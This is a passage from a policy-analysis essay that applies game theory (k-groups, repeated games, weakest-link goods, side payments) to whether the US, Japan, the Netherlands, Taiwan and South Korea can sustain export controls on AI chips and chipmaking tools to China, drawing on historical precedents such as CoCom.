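An agreement need not include everyone who benefits from it. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how few people could gain by restraining themselves if everyone else did not. He considered groups in which each member does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all cooperated. He called the size of the smallest coalition that gains by cooperating on its own *k*, hence the term k-group. If *k* equals the size of the whole group, an agreement is worth having only if everyone signs it. If *k* is smaller, a coalition can gain without the free riders, although the free riders gain more.

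Schelling assumed identical members, so only the number who joined mattered. The five producers value enforcement differently, so it matters which of them join. In the invented example, enforcement is worth 10 to the United States, 3 to Japan, 2 each to Taiwan and South Korea, and 1 to the Netherlands. If enforcement costs 12, some possible coalitions do as follows.

| States that pay | Combined gain | Left after paying 12 |
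|---|---|---|
| United States and Japan | 13 | 1 |
| United States and Taiwan | 12 | 0 |
| United States, Taiwan and South Korea | 14 | 2 |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | −4 |

The United States and Japan, the k-group, are the only pair that comes out ahead, but their joint surplus is only 1. Japan will pay at most 3 and the United States at most 10, so the American share of the cost has to fall between 9 and 10. If they split the cost in proportion to their gains, the United States nets 0.77 and Japan 0.23. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands gain 5 between them and pay nothing.

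Japan has good reason to hold out. If it refuses and the United States turns to Taiwan and South Korea, those three still have a net gain of 2, and Japan gets its full 3 instead of 0.23. When a k-group exists, fewer governments have to agree, but its existence doesn't determine which governments will take part if more than one combination would be enough.

The cost of 12 has to include the cost of stopping Dutch sales of EUV machines. In Schelling's example, whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to share its cost. If they want to limit the catch, the number who stay outside the agreement matters more, because enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless. Restricting EUV machines is like funding the lighthouse, because there is only one seller to compensate, while restricting etching tools is like limiting the catch, because companies in several countries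 make them.

### Cooperation after a leader's decline

Snidal concluded from simple formal models that a hegemon's decline may leave the group as a whole better off and distribute the results more fairly, which hegemonic stability theory rules out. He pointed out that the theory has to assume states cannot act collectively, so that nobody takes over when a weakened leader stops contributing. If states can act collectively, others may start to contribute.

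A change to the invented example shows how this could happen. When basic enforcement costs 8, the United States pays for it alone and stops there, although spending another 6 on a stricter version would raise every state's gain by half. If the American gain from basic enforcement falls from 10 to 7 while Japan's rises from 3 to 6, no state will pay 8 alone. The five then have to negotiate, and the stricter version is the best option they can fund together. The table shows one way to share its cost of 14.

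| State | Net gain before, with the United States paying alone | Gain from stricter enforcement after the decline | Payment | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Japan | 3 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| South Korea | 2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Total | 10 | 27.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Every state, including the United States, does better than before, although part of Japan's improvement comes from its caring more about enforcement. If the five fail to reach a deal, they get nothing and would have been better off with the hegemon.

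Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported Snidal's conclusion but called his defence of it ill-founded. They replaced his reasoning with a model they considered theoretically sounder and went further than he had, finding that small states may gain from a leader's decline and that, surprisingly, the leader may too. The conclusion therefore no longer depends on Snidal's derivation, but a model of this kind can show only that an outcome is possible, not how often it occurs.

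Jon Hovi, one of the two, also doubted that small groups usually face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating whatever the others do. In *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, Hovi (1986) argued that many of them play Chicken, in which each member would rather leave contributing to the others but will contribute if too few of them do. If the game repeats, one can predict roughly how many members will contribute but not which ones. After the American decline in the example, the other four states would gain 11 from basic enforcement, which costs 8, so even the United States can hope that they will provide it without American help. A more equal group has more members who might contribute, but also more who can wait for others to do so.

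Equality may still make threats more believable. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, modelled two countries that share a stable currency system. Either can devalue its currency to win sales from the other, but each devaluation damages the system, and the two countries bear that damage in proportion to their size. Take a devaluation that wins 6 from the other country and does total damage of 10:

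- If the countries are equal, each devaluation costs each of them 5. The victim retaliates, since it recovers 6 at a cost of 5. Both then end up 10 worse off than at the start, so neither begins.
- If one country has a fifth of the total size, its own devaluation costs it only 2. The larger country would have to suffer another 8 to recover 6, so it does not retaliate, and the small country gets away with it.

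Eichengreen concluded that systems of similarly sized countries were the most likely to be stable. His reasoning applies to chips when the only possible punishment is resuming sales to China, because the United States has the most to lose from those sales. It does not apply to punishments aimed at a single ally, such as cutting off parts for one company's machines.

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, combined public goods and repeated games, which earlier models had generally treated separately. In their model, the leading state chooses a coalition and the level of effort that every member must make. A larger member produces more of the good with the same effort. If someone shirks, the whole coalition stops producing for a fixed number of rounds. The leader must set the required effort low enough that the smallest member would rather comply than free ride.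 The leader must also prefer a temporary halt to continuing without the shirker, or nobody will believe the threat to stop.

Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of groups of states and found that larger leaders demanded more from narrower coalitions. In groups made up mostly of small states, moving from the smallest leader they tried to the largest raised the average demand from 1.80 to 2.86 and cut the coalition's share of the other states' combined size from about 44 to 32 per cent. Large leaders do badly at holding broad coalitions together because, as Olson argued, few would believe their threat to stop producing the good. Stone and colleagues concluded that the real puzzle was how states cooperate during hegemony, not after it.

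Their result requires some limit on how far the leader can adjust its demands to each country, though not exactly equal effort from every member. They acknowledge that tailored quotas could bring every country in, but dismiss this as unrealistic because most international agreements use general formulas. Five governments with different specialities are an exception, since they could agree on one list for Dutch lithography and another for Japanese coating machines. They should therefore face a milder trade-off between a deep agreement and a broad one than a hundred states negotiating over emissions.

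The model also suggests that leaders are more credible when they want the good enough to make large sacrifices themselves. Stone and colleagues compare two rounds of sanctions against the Soviet Union. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States imposed a grain embargo that hurt its own farmers. After the suppression of the Polish trade union Solidarity in 1981, it was unwilling to do the same, and it had less success in organising others. It threatened European subsidiaries of American companies, then backed down when the Europeans called its bluff.

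### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose each government decides every year whether to let its toolmakers sell to China. A government that sells while the others refrain receives 5. If all refrain, each receives 3, and if all sell, each receives 1. In a single year, a government does better by selling. But if everyone refrains until somebody sells, and everyone sells from then on, the first government to sell receives 5 once and 1 every year after, instead of 3 every year. Political scientists call this influence of later years on present choices the shadow of the future.

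The comparison depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year. A government with a *δ* of 0.9 treats next year's 1 as worth 0.9 now. Refraining forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Selling is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint therefore holds if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* has to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

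This assumes that the others find out and respond within a year. If they take two years, the cheat receives 5 for two years before its income drops to 1, and restraint holds only if *δ*² is at least 0.5. For a delay of *m* years, the condition is *δ*^*m* ≥ 0.5.

| Years before the others respond | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |

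*δ* has to reflect the chance that the controls will become pointless as well as a government's patience, so a government that looks patient enough to pass any of these tests may still fail. China may learn to make the tools itself, or developers may need fewer advanced chips to build a dangerous system. If a government would otherwise count next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's but sees a one-in-three chance each year that the controls will become pointless, its effective discount factor is about 0.63. It then refrains from selling if the others would catch it within a year, but sells if they would need two.

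A larger gain from selling alone also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the payoff from selling alone were 9 instead of 5, the threshold for cooperation would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, even with a prompt response. Backfilling can increase that payoff, because each additional government that refrains leaves more orders for the one that doesn't. One of the possible cases Schelling drew shows the same pattern, with the advantage of staying out growing as more people join the coalition.

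A threat to punish a cheat forever is also hard to believe, since carrying it out would destroy the restriction for everybody. If the others sell for two years and then return to restraint, *δ* has to be at least 0.62, or at least 0.54 if they sell for three. A single year of punishment would not deter a government that discounts the future at all, because the cheat would lose 2, the same amount it gained a year earlier.

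Quick detection therefore reduces the need for patience or severe punishment. Stone and colleagues model an international institution as allowing members to respond every round instead of every second round. In their model, this enlarges the coalition and raises what each member contributes. Their real-world example is GATT, which had no enforcement powers before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995 but made cheating easier to recognise by clarifying what members expected of one another.

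Schelling noted that discipline usually depends on whether a group can observe each member's choices or only the total. Investigators who find banned chips in a Chinese data centre know that somebody let the chips through, but they may not know which country's inspectors to blame. Shared licensing records and serial numbers would help them trace where the chips came from.

Even after the states identify a cheat, at least one of them has to punish it. Resuming sales to China punishes everyone, so the group might prefer a penalty aimed at the cheat alone, such as withholding parts. Having many potential punishers can then be a disadvantage. Hovi cites a proof about the volunteer's dilemma, in which any one person can provide the good and each hopes that another will. If each person volunteers with the equilibrium probability, the chance that anyone volunteers falls as the group grows.

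Suppose every government gains equally when a broken rule is restored, and a government that punishes the violator loses half that amount. A government that knows no other can punish the violator will do so itself. With two possible punishers, the chance that at least one acts is 75 per cent, and with four it is about 60 per cent. Second-order free riding can therefore arise even in a group of five, which supports the view that a hegemon is necessary. An agreement could reduce the problem by naming in advance who will impose which penalty.

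### Proposals for AI agreements

The most detailed plan for using the five producers in this way is the Secure Chips Agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not comply with international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set standards for training the most capable AI systems and monitor whether states followed them. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any state until the agency had found it compliant.

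Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is among the newest AI chips, so restricting those would leave most of the chip trade untouched. These AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state could not stay at the frontier by stockpiling them.

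The plan would begin by tracking each chip under a unique identity in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would then check who held the chips, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Future chips might confirm their own location by responding to a coded signal, since a chip farther away than its owner claimed would take longer to respond. These measures would shorten the delay in the repeated game, at least for finished chips, but they would not reveal whether a government had licensed a chipmaking tool too generously.

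Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a related bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and keep outsiders from undercutting both commitments. Some export-control specialists have the more limited aim of creating a small successor to CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc. Their reason is that the main existing forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia.

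Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went much further in 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and ban research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The coalition's inspectors would track chips and check what their owners used them for.

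| Proposal | Who has to join | What members gain | Who acts against a violator | What it assumes about the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | The five producers | Access to new chips, and protection from unsafe systems built elsewhere | Members, by refusing chips | It keeps its chip controls under either party |
| *Chips for Peace* | The United States and allies in the chip supply chain | Shared benefits of AI, and protection from outsiders who undercut the rules | Members, by restricting outsiders' access to chips | It regulates its own developers and shares the benefits |
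| Small successor to CoCom | Close allies that make the technology | Faster decisions and fewer vetoes | Each government, against its own companies | It lets allies help decide what to restrict |
| Superintelligence agreement | The United States and China at least | Protection from a system that nobody can control | Member governments | It halts its own leading developers |

Access to chips is a strong incentive for states that import them, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield expects to resent the rules. It is a weaker incentive for some of the producers. Other states can't deny Taiwan the chips that its own factories make, so they would have to withhold something else, such as machines or designs. Belfield expects producers to join because they share a concern about dangerous AI and value their alliance with the United States. He argues that once they have regulated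 their own developers, they will not tolerate a "compute haven" that undercuts them. All five may want somebody to close such a haven, but each may prefer that another state do it, which is the volunteer's dilemma, and Belfield does not say which of them would go first.

Belfield also assumes that bipartisan American support will keep the chip controls in place for the foreseeable future. That seemed safer to assume in 2024 than in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The superintelligence agreement would require more of the United States, which would have to stop its own companies. But it would also bring in China, removing the buyer that makes cheating so profitable for a toolmaking country today.

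## The view that even a small group of producers will free ride

As long as China is a customer and not a party to the agreement, each of the five producers can profit from the others' restraint by filling the orders they turn down. All five share whatever security results from a blocked sale, but only a few companies in one country lose the income. Sceptics conclude that five governments can fail at this as easily as fifty, because being a small group helps them see who is still selling but doesn't compensate anyone for lost sales.

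Free riding can also occur when countries move their supply chains out of China. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes a "first-mover penalty", in which the first country to leave pays the costs and loses access to the market while the others wait and free ride.

### How separate efforts combine

Olson's model adds contributions together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. In some, only the largest contribution counts, and in others only the smallest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three kinds with the walls of a city. In the example in the last column of the table, five governments put efforts of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 into blocking a sale.

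| Kind of good | What the group gets | Varian's illustration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total of all efforts | One wall, whose strength depends on all the builders' work | 13 |
| Best shot | The largest single effort | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | 5 |
| Weakest link | The smallest single effort | One wall, which is only as good as its lowest stretch | 1 |

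In Varian's model of the summation and best-shot cases, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes the entire contribution and the others free ride. Members have much less room to free ride on a weakest-link good, because a member who contributes less than the others reduces the good for itself too. Hirshleifer found that groups under-provide weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supports this with laboratory experiments in which players chose their contributions in sequence. They free rode least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games.

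This looks encouraging for chip restrictions, because backfilling makes them close to a weakest-link good. Varian shows that identical members can reach the best level of a weakest-link good without payments or penalties. They may settle on a lower level, since nobody gains by doing more than the laxest member. A minimum standard with a penalty for falling below it helps, because everyone then knows which level to expect from the others. For chips, the standard might be a published list of machines that every government refuses to license.

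Governments differ, though, and the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit for all of them. A bigger group is more likely to contain a very reluctant member, so Varian concluded that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. Suppose each government has a 90 per cent chance of enforcing the restrictions, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them enforce is then 81 per cent for two governments, 59 per cent for five and only 12 per cent for twenty. A smaller group is therefore more reliable, even if every member can see what the others are doing.

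### Which stages one state can close

A Chinese chip factory needs lithography machines, etching tools, chemicals and much else. If it cannot get one indispensable item, the rest are of little use, so the most tightly closed stage of the supply chain decides the outcome. That makes refusals at different stages a best-shot good. Within a single stage, however, the factory can buy from whichever supplier is still selling, which makes refusals there a weakest-link good. If *d* measures how strictly a state refuses to sell, then

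denial = the maximum, over all stages, of (the minimum *d* among that stage's suppliers)

Suppose the Netherlands restricts sales of EUV lithography machines with a strictness of 9. The United States also restricts etching tools at 9, but Japan restricts them only at 3. Buyers then face a strictness of 3 for etching tools and 9 for EUV machines. If a chip factory cannot operate without EUV, the overall strictness is 9.

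| Stage | Main producers that could fill an order | Who has to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | The Netherlands alone |
| DUV lithography | Netherlands, Japan | Both, for machines that Nikon or Canon can match |
| Etching and deposition tools | United States, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | Every state that makes a usable substitute |
| Advanced photoresist | Japan | Japan, for most types |
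| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Both |
| Design of advanced AI chips | United States | The United States, for nearly all the best designs |

EUV lithography is the easiest stage to restrict, partly because ASML has no competitor. *Why US Semiconductor Export Controls Backfire*, in The Diplomat, notes that the machines are also extremely hard to copy and too large and fragile to smuggle easily. It compares unilateral controls on other tools to "damming half the river". Dutch and Japanese companies kept delivering equipment to China for months after the United States restricted tools in October 2022.

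American officials had tried to avoid this. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the 2022 rules covered 11 types of advanced equipment for which American technology had no foreign substitute. Targeting such equipment is a sensible way to look for stages that one state can close alone, but it works only while nobody else learns to make the equipment. Kyungtae Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, argues that a chokepoint sanction encourages less productive companies to enter the market. Unless nearly all the old and new suppliers cooperate, the sanction helps foreign companies and hurts those of the country that imposed it.

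Even EUV has limits as a chokepoint. CEPA's *No Carrots, Just Sticks* noted in 2024 that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made seven-nanometre chips with older DUV machines. Those chips were behind the best available but good enough to worry Washington. To stop their production, governments have to cut off access to DUV lithography or another stage of chipmaking, which usually takes more than one government.

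Memory might be easier to restrict than the table suggests, at least for now. South Korean and American companies make substitutes for each other, so in normal times, if one country refused to sell, the customer would buy from the other. But CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes a severe memory shortage in 2026, with data centres expected to take 70 per cent of all memory chips. A company that has already promised its output to American data centres has little left to offer China. While the shortage lasts, each country's refusal removes some supply that the other cannot quickly replace, so memory behaves more like a summation good.

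### Who loses sales and who would have to pay

In earlier versions of the invented example, the five producers could divide the cost of enforcement as they liked. But lost sales fall on whichever states the companies are in. Suppose a restriction on tools and memory works only if all five states take part, and its value to each state is the same as before. It costs the United States 6 in lost sales, Japan 4, the Netherlands 3, South Korea 2 and Taiwan 1.

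| State | Gain from restriction | Lost sales | Net before payments | Paid (−) or received (+) | Net after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 6 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 3 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The restriction is worth 18 and costs 16, so the group as a whole should want it. Taiwan has no reason to cheat, since it would recover 1 in sales and lose 2 in security. Japan would recover 4 and lose 3, so it refuses to join, and the Netherlands refuses for the same reason. The United States can bring Japan in for 1 and the Netherlands for 2, and still come out 1 ahead. (Each would want slightly more than that, as would South Korea, because these payments only let them break even.)

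In this example, Japan refuses a deal that would leave it worse off. Because no restriction then comes into force, Japan is not, strictly speaking, free riding, though it might look that way from Washington. The remedy is a better deal that compensates Japan for its losses.

Caparrós and Finus (2016) prove a general version of this in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*. They call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. When members differ and cannot pay one another, no coalition that improves on acting separately is stable, because it would have to include the least interested member, which would do better outside. If members can pay one another, there is always at least one stable coalition that improves on acting separately. In the payment scheme they study, each member receives what it would have had after leaving,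 plus a share of the surplus.

In their model, inequality helps hold a coalition together most when one member wants the good far more than the others and can pay them, and no member wants it far less than the rest. The United States fits the first description well, but the Netherlands in this example wants the good far less than the others, which makes the coalition harder to hold together. The groups that are easiest to stabilise also tend to gain the least from cooperating, because their least interested member would have done nearly as much without an agreement.

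Backfilling can raise the total compensation needed above what the United States can offer. Suppose the other four stop selling before Japan has agreed to join, and Japanese companies pick up sales worth 2 that American companies gave up. Japan would now gain 2 by staying out and lose 1 by joining, so it needs 3 instead of 1. The Dutch are still asking for 2, which brings the total to 5, but the United States can offer only 4.

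The order in which governments act therefore matters. CSIS gives two reasons why the United States moved first in 2022. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs they were unwilling to bear themselves. Moving first may have earned goodwill, but it also let allied companies make the sales that American companies had given up while negotiations continued, which gave allied governments a reason to delay.

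### The case for offsetting uneven costs

Sojun Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its AI export controls impose on allied economies. He points to Japan, which agreed to restrict tools in 2023 although some policymakers and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and harming companies that rely on Chinese customers. He argues that coordination has been hard even among governments with the same strategic goals.

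Teece and Linden warned in a 2023 Hoover Institution chapter, *US Allies, Partners, and Friends*, that cooperation "will not be sustained" if it is only a continuing cost to companies that do business with China. They want the United States and its partners to lower trade barriers among themselves, so that new business makes up for what they lose in China. This would spare Congress from voting to pay foreign companies, but it would be slow and imprecise. A tariff cut helps whoever exports the product, and more Dutch exports of other goods would not easily replace ASML's Chinese orders.

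ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) has the same timing problem, since it predicts that better access to allied markets will offset South Korea's lost exports to China only gradually. The harm to South Korea also goes beyond lost sales. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, notes that South Korean chipmakers have factories in China and worry about getting the equipment to maintain and expand them.

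Washington has so far offered allies little that resembles the payments in the table. Exempting Dutch and Japanese exports from the foreign direct product rule spared their companies a penalty but did not compensate them for lost sales. Joint research has been more useful to Japan. In 2022 the United States and Japan agreed to work together on two-nanometre chips and announced a research centre in Japan that would use American equipment and expertise, though Teece and Linden do not present this as payment for export controls.

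The American initiative Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, comes closer. In March 2026, DIGITIMES reported on a planned investment fund that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind the initiative, described as major direct support for allies' industries. The fund would be a voluntary consortium of sovereign wealth funds and other investors, expected to include SoftBank of Japan and Temasek of Singapore, so allies would provide part of the money themselves. Because investors choose projects for their returns, the fund has no obvious reason to favour the companies that lost the most in China.

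The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would require the administration to seek matching controls from countries that make key chipmaking tools. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), officials would have 120 days to report on any "additional incentives needed", but the text provides no money for them. If the allies had not acted after 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on those countries' exports, with one possible extension of 60 days. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the Senate version puts more stress on "positive incentives" but finds the two bills identical in substance.

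*Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch government joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while lobbying against the MATCH Act. The government evidently did not regard membership as something it received in exchange for consenting to the Act.

### Whether side payments would be enough

Side payments solve the problem in the table because everybody knows the numbers. In practice, the Dutch government knows more than the American one about what a restriction would cost ASML, and it would gain by exaggerating. If the Dutch claim a loss of 5 when the true loss is 3, the United States faces a total bill of 5 and may abandon a restriction that would have been worthwhile. ASML's published sales limit such claims (China provided 27 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS), but nobody can observe the orders the company would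 have won in later years.

Chinese retaliation could add to a state's losses from enforcing restrictions. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. These included Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips based in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of the company. China then restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, and Volvo and Volkswagen warned of factory closures. A few weeks later the United States suspended its new rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The Dutch denied acting under American pressure, and seizing a company is not the same as restricting exports. But European manufacturers suffered in a dispute that Washington helped to start and then partly settled with Beijing.

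In the example, the group's total surplus is only 2. If the Netherlands lost 1 to retaliation, the United States could compensate it and break even. If the five together lost more than 2, the restriction would leave the group worse off, however they divided the losses.

Tan proposes that the allies deter retaliation by promising to respond together, for instance by all withholding machine tools or aircraft parts. If China believed the promise, joining would be less risky. But each government would prefer that the others give up those exports, so the promise creates a second-order free-rider problem. Tan accepts that the promise would need full commitment from every member.

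Payment cannot settle some objections to export restrictions, or at least nobody has named a sum that would. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The trade minister told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters account carried by a Chinese state newspaper (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). His complaint was about who has authority over Dutch exports. A payment might make the Dutch more willing to restrict sales themselves, but it would not settle that complaint.

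### Whether a shared fear of China would be enough

Governments need no compensation if each fears China enough to accept its own losses. With a summation good, where contributions add up, each member still hopes the others will contribute, even when the shared threat grows. Cooperation is easier with a weakest-link good, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, because a member whose gain exceeds its own losses has no reason to hold back. Hirshleifer used this reasoning to explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

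A modest increase in concern would be enough for Japan, whose gain in the example would have to rise from 3 to more than 4. The Dutch gain would have to rise from 1 to more than 3, so the Netherlands would have to value the restriction more than three times as highly as it does.

Alan Estevez, who then ran US export controls, said of China's military use of advanced technology that "it does frighten our allies", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). At the same event, a Boeing executive said companies were still worried that China would retaliate against the other goods they sold there. Teece and Linden cite a survey of a hundred companies that matter to Japan's economic security. Most saw China as a serious risk in the medium or long term, yet none planned to reduce the share of its sales that went to China. Companies answer to shareholders and might be expected to leave security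 to the government, but they also lobby that government, and their losses are much easier to count than the public's gain in safety.

### Whether control of different stages would be enough

The most promising reply to the sceptics is that China needs every stage of chip production, so the group can choose the cheapest one to close. If the Dutch refusal to sell EUV machines were enough on its own, the restriction would still be worth 18 in the example, but its only cost would be the 3 borne by the Dutch. They would need a payment of 2, which the United States could make and still gain 8, so the group would be privileged again. Japan would also gain by paying the Dutch 2 and might wait for the United States to do it, but a restriction that cheap can survive some free riding.

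Closing a second stage insures against China finding a way round the first, but governments have less reason to close it. Suppose any closed stage has a 20 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. Closing EUV lithography is then worth 14.4 to the group on average. If Japan also closed a stage at a cost of 4, the expected gain would rise by only 2.88, which is less than the cost. If the chance of failure were 50 per cent, Japan's closure would add 4.5 and be worth its cost to the group. But Japan would receive only 0.75 of that gain, so it would need to be paid 3.25 to cover the rest of its cost. Each government can also point to the other's refusal to sell as a reason to keep selling, which is the free riding that Hirshleifer expected with best-shot goods.

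This assumes that China has to make its own chips. If it can buy them abroad, refusing to sell it machines achieves much less. Tan objects that the United States agreed to sell China Nvidia H200 chips, which are made with EUV machines that the Netherlands, at high cost to itself, refuses to sell there. Rostoum and Eitel, in *Chip Challenge*, ask why Europeans should give up lithography sales if Washington is willing to make money from export licences, as it did in a revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD. If purchases of finished chips halved the value of the restriction on tools and memory, it would be worth 9 and still cost 16, and no set of payments could make it worthwhile. The EUV restriction would still be worth 9 against a Dutch loss of 3, but the Dutch share of the gain would fall to 0.5 and the payment they would need would rise to 2.5.

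## How earlier groups of supplier states held together

Governments faced this problem with other goods long before advanced chips existed. From 1949 to 1994, the Western allies restricted what their companies sold to communist countries. Since 1975, exporters of nuclear technology have limited sales that could help a buyer build a bomb, and since 1987 nearly every country has agreed to stop using gases that destroy the ozone layer. Historians can look up who paid and who punished violators, so these cases can be studied without invented numbers.

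### CoCom and American aid

The closest precedent for the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in January 1950 with seven members and eventually had seventeen, including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body with no treaty, probably no written agreement of any kind, and no power to enforce its decisions. Delegates met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses. A government that wanted to let a company sell an embargoed item had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it.

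Under CoCom's unanimity rule, a single member could block the sale of any listed item or, if it wanted looser controls, keep a new item off the list. The rule worked only if governments asked for approval, because CoCom could not stop a sale that a member licensed without telling the others.

The United States was clearly the hegemon when CoCom began, since Western Europe was rebuilding with American aid. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, Congress passed the Battle Act in 1951, which threatened to end "all military, economic, or financial assistance" to countries that allowed embargoed exports to the Soviet bloc. Figures from the Office of Technology Assessment show that the allies had a lot to lose.

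| Year | American aid to Western Europe ($ million) | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe ($ million) | Aid per dollar of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6,276 | 1,844 | 3.4 |
| 1951 | 2,872 | 1,756 | 1.6 |
| 1953 | 4,132 | 1,700 | 2.4 |
| 1955 | 2,008 | 2,458 | 0.8 |

The United States never carried out its threat to end aid. The Act let a president continue aid if ending it would damage American security, and presidents cited CoCom's exceptions to justify continuing it. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether officials had avoided a confrontation.

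*Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), a study of the official records by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, supports the second explanation. In early 1950 some officials in the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercing the allies if high-level talks failed, but the State Department opposed this and prevailed. Mastanduno found that winning allied support was by far the hardest part of the American policy, even though the United States was at the height of its economic power.

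The Korean War did more to win that support. After it began in June 1950, European governments took the danger of a Soviet attack more seriously, and CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later. Aid per dollar of Eastern trade fell by half over the same period, so the allies accepted the longer list even though they had less aid to lose. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* traces American leverage partly to the allies' trust in American security guarantees, which matter more when governments expect a war. The Korean War probably increased both the allies' fear and their dependence on the United States, and the aid figures can't separate the two effects.

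Once the war ended, Britain proposed much shorter lists. In August 1954 the members cut the number of industrial items under some form of control from 474 to 252. American officials accepted the cut and got better enforcement in return. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules that CoCom had adopted for China during the war. Other allies followed, while the United States kept its own embargo and did not punish them.

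By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment thought American leverage over the members had disappeared, yet the Europeans and Japanese still considered CoCom useful. Keohane's theory predicts this, since he argues that a regime needs less support to continue than to begin. But members were also using more exceptions, and the value of those approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had the strictest reputation of any member but was the main user of exceptions, with American companies receiving 500 of the 1,035 approved in 1978. Computers were among the goods most often on the list, and American companies were the preferred suppliers.

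### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s several West European governments agreed to buy Soviet gas, and their companies won contracts to equip the pipeline that would carry it. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. One of these licensees was the French company Alsthom-Atlantique, which made turbine rotors to a General Electric design.

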